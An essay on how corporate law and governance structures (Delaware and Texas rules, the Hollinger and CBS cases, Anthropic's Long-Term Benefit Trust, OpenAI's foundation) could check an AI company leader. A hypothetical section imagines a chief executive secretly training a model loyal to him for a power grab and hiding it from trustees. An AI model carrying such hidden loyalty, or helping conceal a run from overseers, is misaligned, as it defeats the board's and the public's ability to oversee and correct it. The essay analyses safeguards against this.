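Allowing only the independent directors to dismiss a safety officer does not protect the officer from a controlling shareholder, because that shareholder chooses the directors. Most large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law often allows such a shareholder to replace every director within a day.

### Replacing a board

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears company disputes, struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board. A board can therefore remove a founder as chief executive but not as a director.

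A controlling shareholder cannot always replace directors at will. If directors serve staggered terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, shareholders normally need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove one early. A controlling shareholder might then have to wait for two annual meetings to win a majority of the board. If the company's charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. But a company cannot use its bylaws, which rank below the charter, to raise the number of votes needed to remove directors. According to the National Law Review (2017), a judge rejected such a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem.

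Unless the charter forbids it, a controlling shareholder with enough votes can act without a meeting by signing a written consent and delivering it to the company. The Delaware Code requires no prior notice or vote, only prompt notice to the other shareholders afterwards, so directors may first learn that they have lost their seats when the consent arrives.

The same method works for bylaws. Even if a charter also lets directors change the bylaws, shareholders keep that power under the Delaware Code. But a bylaw may not conflict with the law or the charter. The charter is harder to change, because the Delaware Code requires the board to propose any amendment before shareholders vote on it. As Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains, nobody can amend a charter against the board's will.

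A company that wanted a threshold rule to last should therefore put it in the charter. A controlling shareholder could delete the rule from the bylaws with one signature, but to delete it from the charter they would first have to install a board willing to propose the deletion, and then vote for it. These extra steps require consent only from people the controlling shareholder can replace, unless the charter also gives another class of shares a vote.

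Staggered terms can fail too. The bylaws set the number of directors unless the charter does, and they can also determine who fills new seats. A controlling shareholder could add ten seats to a board of nine, fill them all and have a majority without removing anybody.

The courts are the remaining limit on controlling shareholders, who owe duties of loyalty to the company. A judge can cancel a step that is technically legal if its purpose is improper.

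### Votes without ownership

A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a company to issue shares with full, limited or no voting rights. Suppose a founder owns 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 900 shares with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%, with only 10% of the equity. If one holder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, that holder needs just over an eleventh of the equity for a majority. If the company then raises money by selling 1,000 shares without votes, the founder's stake falls to 5%, but they keep 53% of the votes.

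Three of the companies building frontier AI have controlling shareholders of this kind. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. At Alphabet, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half. Neither has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other or of outside shareholders. This is a small check, and it would disappear if one of them bought the other's voting shares.

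Elon Musk has much stronger control of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) summarises the prospectus of 20 May 2026. Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which have ten. Fortune (2026) reported that investors who wrote to the company before the filing had put his equity share at 42%.

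SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Under the prospectus, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he holds nearly all of those shares. In a June 2026 letter, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an American shareholders' group, also objected to a provision that lets Class B holders, voting on their own, elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, so Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board.

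A SpaceX director who held a key would thus be in a weaker position than the four OpenAI directors who were at least able to remove Sam Altman for a few days in 2023.

### Conrad Black and the Hollinger board

Directors have nevertheless beaten a controlling shareholder. Hollinger International published the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*, and its chairman and chief executive, Conrad Black, controlled it through a chain of companies. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), Black owned over 65% of a private company, which owned about 78% of a holding company, which owned 30.3% of Hollinger International. Multiplied together, these stakes gave him about 15% of the equity. But some of the holding company's shares carried ten votes each, so he controlled 72.8% of the votes.

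In May 2003 an investment firm demanded an inquiry into more than $70 million of payments to Black and other executives. The board set up a committee of three new directors, whom Black had helped to recruit. By late October the committee had concluded that $15.6 million paid to Black and three colleagues, and another $16.55 million paid to the holding company, lacked proper authorisation.

Black could have removed the whole board by written consent. Because he feared an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, he instead signed an agreement in November to resign as chief executive, repay the money and lead a sale of the company or its newspapers for the equal benefit of all shareholders. He had already begun talking to the Barclay brothers, British businessmen who wanted the *Telegraph*, and he went on to arrange a private sale of the holding company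 to them, which would have given them control of the newspapers without an auction.

When the directors considered blocking such a deal, Black threatened to remove them. He also threatened to sue two of them and mentioned that he knew where they had personal assets he could seize. In January 2004 the company accepted a court order the SEC had sought. Under the order, a monitor would take over the committee's investigation if new directors came in without the support of 80% of the existing ones. Black could still replace the board, but doing so would no longer stop the investigation.

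The directors removed Black as chairman on 17 January. Three days later they formed a committee of every director except Black, his wife and an ally, with power to act for the company. Black responded with a written consent that rewrote the bylaws. The new bylaws abolished the committee and required every director to attend and agree before the board could take any major decision, which gave Black a veto. The directors treated the new bylaws as invalid. On 25 January their committee adopted a rights plan, which would have heavily diluted the Barclays' stake if they bought control without the board's agreement.

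The court heard three days of evidence and ruled on 26 February, 32 days after the committee adopted the plan. It blocked the sale and upheld the rights plan. The judge, Leo Strine, accepted that Delaware's statute allowed shareholders to impose bylaws like Black's, but he struck them down because Black had used them to complete a series of breaches of contract and of his duty of loyalty. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in April 2005, as the Delaware Corporate and Commercial Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005) records.

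This is the best evidence that insiders can hold firm, because Black had chosen most of these directors and knew them personally, yet they resisted him. But they had help that an AI company's directors might lack. The payments had left records, and Black had signed a contract that he then broke. Above all, a federal regulator was already investigating, which made it dangerous for him to dismiss the board. In an earlier case, *Frantz*, Delaware's Supreme Court had upheld equally strict bylaws because the majority shareholder who imposed them had done nothing wrong.

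### CBS against its owner

The directors of the broadcaster CBS tried a bolder defence in 2018. Shari Redstone effectively controlled 79.6% of CBS's votes through a family company, National Amusements, which owned only 10.3% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which her family also controlled. On 13 May, a committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would not be good for the other shareholders. They feared she would replace the board to force it through.

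The CBS directors planned to give every shareholder new voting shares. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), this would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to 17% without changing anyone's share of the equity. The directors would not issue the shares until the courts had ruled on the plan. They sued on Monday and asked for an order to stop Redstone from changing the board or the bylaws before their meeting on Thursday evening.

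On Wednesday, about an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had already amended the bylaws by written consent. Any dividend now needed the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. The board had fourteen members, so approval required thirteen votes. Three directors were National Amusements' nominees, and without them the plan could get at most eleven.

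The judge, Andre Bouchard, kept things as they were overnight, then refused the order on Thursday. He found that the directors had a plausible claim and that the new bylaw showed their fears were not speculative. But he thought the court could repair any harm later by cancelling the bylaw, reinstating directors or undoing a wrongful merger. He also relied on earlier cases that recognised a controlling shareholder's right to move first to protect their control, and no court had ever granted what the directors were asking for.

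CBS said it would hold its board vote anyway, Courthouse News reported in *Judge Denies CBS Request for TRO in Redstone Case*. The two sides settled that September, and six new directors joined the board. The directors had delayed a merger with Viacom by about eighteen months, but by November 2019 the board had reversed itself and the merger was imminent. A judge then found a "credible basis" for suspecting that Redstone had abused her control and ordered CBS to give a shareholder documents about the decision, the Delaware Corporate and Commercial Litigation Blog noted.

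The case also shows how hard it is for directors to decide when to act against a controlling shareholder. By suing openly, the directors gave Redstone two days to rewrite the bylaws. Secrecy might not have worked any better. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, one of the cases Bouchard relied on, the court faulted a board for keeping its controlling shareholder "in the dark" about a plan to dilute him, because he could have removed directors had he known.

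Directors trying to stop a power grab could argue irreparable harm, the condition that CBS's directors failed to meet. A court can unwind a merger, but it cannot reverse a training run that has already produced a dangerous model, or take back power seized with that model. To show that the harm was also imminent, the directors would need evidence of what the run is for. The court took three days in one of the two cases and about a month in the other. A leader could finish many training runs in a month, so an emergency order would matter more than the final judgment.

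### Delaware's 2025 law and the move to Texas

Delaware's SB 21, enacted in March 2025, made it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Courts had generally required two approvals before they would defer to such a deal, one from independent directors and one from the other shareholders. Now either approval is enough, except when the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else. According to Open Casebook, once a deal qualifies, a court can neither block it nor award damages for a breach of duty connected with it.

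The law also makes it easier for a director to count as disinterested. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, the court must presume that the director is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise. It is not enough to show only that the controlling shareholder nominated or elected the director. So a director whom the controlling shareholder could dismiss at any time can supply the independent approval that protects the deal.

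Shareholders can also see less than directors. They are entitled to formal records such as minutes and the papers given to the board. To get anything more, such as emails, they normally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Directors have a broader right to inspect the company's books, and a company that refuses must prove that the director's purpose is improper. That right is valuable to a keyholder, but it ends when the director loses the seat.

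A shareholder challenged SB 21 as an unconstitutional limit on the Court of Chancery's powers, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026).

SB 21 would probably not protect a secret power grab. Approval counts only if the directors or shareholders knew the material facts, and a plotter would hide them. The law also leaves courts free to block actions that break the charter or the bylaws, and to review devices meant to prevent a change in the board. The bylaws that Black imposed would therefore still be open to challenge, and a training run that bypassed a threshold rule in the charter would be too, if that rule was still in force.

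Delaware corporate law no longer governs SpaceX. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla, which the state's Supreme Court later restored, and within weeks SpaceX became a Texas corporation. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, that shareholders must hold before they can sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake costs $30 billion. Few investors apart from the largest funds could meet that threshold, and those funds rarely sue.

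Under these rules, a keyholder whom Musk had dismissed could not count on other shareholders to sue. Texas argues that the rules protect companies from nuisance suits, and many shareholder suits do benefit lawyers more than anyone else. Controlling shareholders can also choose which state's law governs them, because the board they elect proposes reincorporating in another state and they have the votes to approve it.

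### DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google

A subsidiary has even less protection, because it has only one shareholder. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more legal independence. Among other ideas, they suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

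Google had ordinary reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind, covered its losses for years and supplied its computers, and few owners would give up control of such an expensive asset. No one had accused Google of planning anything improper. DeepMind's founders were right to ask for a check before any dispute arose, but by then their only leverage was the threat to leave. Their position was strongest before the sale, when they could have refused to sell without a binding guarantee.

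DeepMind's founders were respected, united and hard to replace, and Google seems to have wanted to keep them. They still could not get a legal right that Google did not want to grant. An internal safety team asking for a veto over Google would have much less to offer in return.

### The case for founder control

Founders and their supporters have a serious argument for these arrangements. Investors can press a company to release a product before it is safe and replace a board that refuses, but a founder who controls the votes can ignore them. OpenAI's directors gave way within days, but a founder with 60% of the votes could have let the share price fall and waited. If such a founder supported the safety team, the team's refusals would be much harder to overturn than at a company whose shareholders could sell to the highest bidder.

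There is some evidence that founder control does not harm investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. American technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with control may make better long-term decisions, but founders of the most promising companies can also demand control more easily. High shareholder returns are also not evidence that a company kept to its mission.

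The argument also assumes that the founder supports the mission and will continue to. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) argues that even people who admire Musk, who is 54, cannot know whether he will still be a fitting leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of the trusts that hold his shares.

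Founder control therefore protects a veto against everyone except the founder, so it gives no protection in a power grab by the founder. It may still be a good tradeoff for most safety disputes, since pressure from investors is common and attempted coups are rare.

A charter could separate the two kinds of protection by giving founders enough votes to resist investors and letting another class of shares elect the directors who hold keys. Only that class could then remove those directors without cause, so the founders could not do so if someone else held its shares. Anthropic has a version of this arrangement. A Class F share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

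## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of managing money for named people. Because it has no beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee, as an ordinary trust does, much depends on the agreement that created it and on who can change that agreement.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets the directors decide how to balance these. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company. It therefore let people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of the directors.

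### Three special classes of shares

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and never expires. The share lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and Anthropic states in its filing that the trust can generally remove them too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds, citing the final prospectus, that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. If the founders or the other directors could withhold that approval, the trustees could fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

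The founders' power comes from a single Class F share held by Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors, and new stock cannot dilute it. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote.

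Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which also carry no right to profits and give them a vote on only a few matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections". An employee who joins a competitor loses the shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

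The founders cannot use their 50.1% to gain control of the board by adding seats, as an ordinary controlling shareholder might. According to the filing, the Class T directors will be a majority of the board's authorised members, so the trust should be entitled to fill enough of any new seats to keep that majority. The Class T directors could also block any charter change that weakened the trust, because charter changes have to start with the board.

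### Who can remove whom

| Position | Who chooses the holder | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | The board |
| Four Class T directors | The trustees, with an extra approval for one seat | The trustees |
| Three other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' company | The same shareholders |
| Trustees | The existing trustees, by majority | Presumably the other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term |

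The chief executive alone cannot remove a Class T director or a trustee, so the Class T directors are better protected than the safety officers, employees and directors of the other companies considered so far. The trustees are even more independent of the chief executive, because they do not work for the company and, according to Anthropic (2026), hold no equity in it. But they are still internal keyholders, because their authority comes from Anthropic's own charter and agreements and the company chose the first trustees, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) records.

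Before the trustees appoint a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The notice gives management time to lobby against a candidate it dislikes, though not a veto.

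The trust has no key of its own. Popular AI notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, which leaves them to choose directors and give advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions, but the trust would have to do so through the directors it chooses.

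If Anthropic gave keys to all seven directors, the threshold would have to be high for the Class T directors to be useful. Suppose the three other directors sided with the chief executive. Under a four-of-seven rule, the chief executive would need only one Class T director to agree, and the remaining three Class T directors could not stop the run. Under a six-of-seven rule, the chief executive would need three of the four Class T directors, so any two of them could block the run.

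### The founders' company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, shares the Class F vote with his sister and with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the continuing founders must agree on how to cast it. If they cannot, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a 60–40 result among Class A shareholders stays 60–40 overall.

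While all seven founders remain, the chief executive needs three of the others. They would be hard to bully, since each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has known him for years. But the number he needs falls as founders leave. If the two siblings voted together, they would need the following support:

| Founders remaining | Votes needed for a majority | Votes needed from other founders |
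|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

The Class F share ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. If exactly three were left and both Amodeis were among them, the two siblings could direct 50.1% of the vote for as long as that lasted. That would take four departures, and the siblings might not agree, but the rule does not prevent it.

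A deadlock that hands the decision to the public is also less likely than it sounds, because seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless one abstains or their number becomes even. Even then, the founders would have some influence through their Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply about 17 billion shares, at least a third of them Class N, so the founders' combined 1.7 billion would be roughly 15% of the Class A vote. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to two charities. If those are Class A shares, they would also count in the vote that the Class F share copies.

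It is unclear whether a co-founder whom Anthropic dismisses also loses their place in Founder LLC. Lichtenberg writes of founders who remain in the LLC, which may not mean the same as remaining at the company. If dismissal ended membership, a chief executive with one ally could dismiss four opponents and hold two of the three remaining votes, so the other founders' seats would depend on him. If dismissed founders kept their votes, he would gain nothing by dismissing them, and they could oppose him without fearing for their jobs.

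The founders' company cannot stop a training run, because it votes only on shareholder matters. It would restrain a chief executive who needed its votes, for example to replace a director or abolish the trust.

### Who can end the trust

Until October 2026 the trust agreement was secret, and outsiders had to infer its contents from Anthropic's charter. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an early version, concluded that the Class T share would exist until the trust gave it up, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers before then. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), found a similar rule in the charter in force just before the offering, under which converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to override the trustees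 therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

A large enough majority of shareholders could evidently override the trust. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85% of shareholders' voting power, and in June Fortune (2026) described a paper that said a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The October filing included the trust and founder agreements among its exhibits. After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

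Mowshowitz's reading is probably the better guide to the present rule, because the earlier reports appeared before the Class E and Class F shares existed. It also gives the Class E shares a clear purpose, since Anthropic would have little reason to create shares with no claim on profits unless it wanted employees' consent for something important. But it is unclear whether the new rule replaced the 85% test or was added to it, and how large a majority of employees must agree.

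The difference would be large in practice. If the 85% test still applied and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders would start with 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 points from Class A shareholders, or about 70% of all Class A votes. If the total included shares whose owners did not vote, even a popular proposal might fail. It would be very hard to win such a vote in the few weeks that a power grab might allow.

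If the founders and employees are enough by themselves, the public's votes do not matter. The chief executive would need the support of three other founders and the required majority of employees. That is far more support than a controlling shareholder needs to dismiss a board by written consent, but most of these people work for the chief executive.

The employees' vote could still be a serious safeguard, because AI systems do not hold Class E shares. A leader might be able to run the AI systems without most of the staff but still need those employees' votes to remove the trust. The strength of this safeguard depends on whether dismissed employees keep their shares. If they do not, the leader could dismiss likely opponents before calling the vote, and the smaller workforce would be easier to win over.

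An agreement that might affect the trustees' independence may still be unpublished. The charter that loops studied mentioned a Voting Agreement between the trust and others, which could have committed the trust to choosing directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement, so Anthropic may have replaced the Voting Agreement, ended it or kept it private.

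### Appointments, vacancies and advice

The trust gained its board majority only in 2026. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four directors since February. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record, says Anthropic had promised this by September 2027, so the company was early. But he answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

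The trust soon lost its majority. In May Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had appointed, resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months the three other directors could win any tied vote, even though the trust had a majority on paper.

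Nothing suggests that Dario Amodei used the tie-break against the trust's directors. The conflict-of-interest exception would probably have covered a vote on his own dismissal, but it might not have covered a vote on a training run that he described as routine. The trustees could have ended the problem by appointing a director, and loops urged them to "get on" with it. Good candidates are hard to find, especially because many qualified people have ties to the AI industry. Even so, the trustees should not have left one of their four seats empty for months, since filling those seats is their main power.

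The trust has also been short of trustees, with one of its five places vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. They were the chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

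Bernanke joined in the summer and Stubbs in October, so two of the four trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public. New trustees, even excellent ones, do not yet know which employees to ask when an official account seems incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put more pressure on the structure, so the two had little time to learn.

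Before the offering, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, so that the trust's directors could intervene. The earlier version in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half the voting power. According to the analysis, a 2% trigger would have been preferable, though its cost to the company was unclear.

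Trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on its limited release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company seems to take them seriously, since it consulted them on such a large decision. But neither this case nor OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows what would have happened if the chief executive had disagreed.

The trustees also have a regular chance to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the trust. An annual commentary could expose a slow drift away from the company's purpose, but it would be much less useful against a run that lasts three weeks. The trustees would also be making their complaint in a document that the company publishes.

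### A hypothetical power grab

Suppose a future chief executive of Anthropic decides to train a model that is secretly loyal to him, and tells staff it is an internal research system. He needs a large share of the company's computing power for a month. The trustees can stop him only if they find out, agree on what to do and control enough directors, and if the company then obeys the board.

The trustees might well not find out about an internal training run. The old rules on advance notice covered transfers of models and shares, and a training run involves neither. The trustees have an agreed right to information from the company, but they need to know what to ask for, and the answers would come from people who report to the chief executive. Their directors could also ask questions. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee,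 but Narasimhan also has a large drug company to run. The best hope would be an engineer who noticed something odd and knew how to reach a trustee.

The independent evaluators whom Anthropic plans to place inside the company could also report directly to the trustees, so that the chief executive could not filter their findings. Giving the trustees a key to each very large run would help too. They would at least know that the run existed, and they could withhold approval until someone they trusted had examined it.

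Once convinced, the trustees could probably act quickly. If they choose directors by majority, as they choose each other, three of the four sitting trustees would need to agree. Unless the charter forbids written consents, the trust could remove and replace its directors within a day, without the help from a court that CBS's directors needed.

The trustees might not need to replace anyone. Dismissing a chief executive takes four of the board's seven votes, so the four existing Class T directors could do it if they all agreed. If one hesitated, the trustees would need a successor willing to join the board that day and vote to dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. A vacant Class T seat would cause the same difficulty, as would an ally of the chief executive who could refuse the additional approval required for the fourth seat. Trustees who took this risk seriously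 would keep a short list of candidates who had already agreed to serve.

Unlike Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive does not sit on the body that would investigate him. The trustees can meet, interview staff and take legal advice without him, though the people they interview might tell him.

Even if the board dismissed the chief executive, he would remain a director, because directors cannot remove one another and the trust does not control his seat. He would also remain in Founder LLC, unless his dismissal removed him from that too. The board would need the people who run the clusters to stop the job, change the passwords and refuse his instructions. They would be getting conflicting orders from a leader they had followed for years and directors they had probably never met.

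He could then ask the founders and employees to overrule the trust. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 had no legal force, but if Mowshowitz is right, a similar movement at Anthropic could legally remove the trust's power. The trustees would have to justify the dismissal at once, as OpenAI's board had to, and they might also face a vote.

The vote could also go the other way. Employees who saw good evidence of a secret loyalty would have good reason to side with the trustees, and so would the other founders, who would lose their own influence if the chief executive succeeded. The trustees only need to stop him from forming the coalition he needs, so they would do well to have their evidence ready before dismissing him and to present it to the staff the same day.

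### Is the trust strong enough?

The May 2024 forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders should not assume the trust would work. The trust's purpose, it reasoned, is to act against people with enormous incentives to get their way, and an agreement could easily leave it too weak to do that even if everyone who drafted it meant well. With OpenAI in mind, the essay also warned that actual power inside an AI company may differ from formal power.

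Anthropic published the trust agreement three years after announcing the trust, which has weakened the complaint about secrecy. But the filing appears to confirm that founders and employees can overrule the trustees, so the complaint about power remains. Critics can also point to the empty seats and to the trustees' dependence on the company for most of their information. Mowshowitz also objects to the trustees' expertise, and thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields, but none of the four became known for work in it.

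The objection that trustees lack technical expertise is weaker for a power grab than for most safety questions. A trustee needs technical help to judge whether a model is dangerous, but Bernanke or Fontaine may be quicker than an AI researcher to recognise an attempt to escape lawful limits. The trustees can hire technical advisers if the company gives them the money and access. The lack of reliable information is a more serious weakness, because even a trustee with excellent judgment cannot act if nobody tells them about the run.

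Defenders of the trust have a good case for letting others overrule it. The trustees choose their successors and can serve an unlimited number of one-year terms. If nobody could overrule them, a handful of people whom no outsider had elected would permanently control the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They could make a terrible mistake or attempt a power grab of their own. The paper that Fortune described presents Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's, but not as a solution to the underlying conflict between mission and money.

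The trustees' lack of equity also matters because they can dismiss a chief executive without losing money if the share price halves. No other group with comparable power over Anthropic's board is in that position. Anthropic's founders each hold shares worth billions, and many of its employees presumably have most of their wealth in the company.

The trust is therefore a real check on a chief executive who acts alone, and a strong one on investors who want faster profits. It is much weaker against a chief executive who has persuaded most of the founders and staff. A popular leader with a plausible story can do that more easily than someone who is obviously plotting.

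Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave and the Class F share ends, because it will still elect most of the board and no founder will have a majority of the other votes. But KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so the trust could find it harder to replace its own appointees in an emergency unless the charter lets it remove them without cause.

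Anthropic could strengthen the trust without giving the trustees unlimited power. It could set a deadline for filling empty seats, require notice of very large internal runs and have the outside evaluators report to the trustees. It could also delay any vote to overrule the trust long enough for employees to hear both sides. But the people who can amend the trust agreement could presumably repeal these rules, and the public accounts of the filing describe no requirement that they ask anyone outside the company.

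## OpenAI's foundation and the state attorneys general

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has promised to warn someone outside the company before weakening its main internal check, the foundation that controls it. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any reduction of its own powers. OpenAI accepted this duty in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation.

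### How the foundation controls the company

The old nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that this stake has made the foundation the country's largest charity.

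The foundation's power over the board comes from special Class N stock, which is unrelated to the Anthropic shares of the same name. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N stock.

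Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee. If the foundation voted a 26% stake against a dismissal, about 90% of all other shares would have to support it. Investors are therefore unlikely to defeat the foundation, so it matters more who controls the foundation.

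### Nine directors on both boards

In June 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety committee. In July David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board. He is only an observer on the company's board.

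If nobody has left since June, the foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). When the foundation supervises the company's directors, those nine are judging themselves, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, cannot outvote them. OpenAI says it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance". One advantage is that directors on both boards hear much more about the business than Anthropic's trustees do.

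The foundation has no shareholders to elect its directors, so its board fills its own vacancies, as it did in the settlement that brought Altman back in 2023. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. That gives them business reasons to stay on good terms with Altman, though it doesn't make them his allies.

Altman has also become harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports on David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Schizer, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him, and any three could block his dismissal. Kolter and Christiano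 would have no vote.

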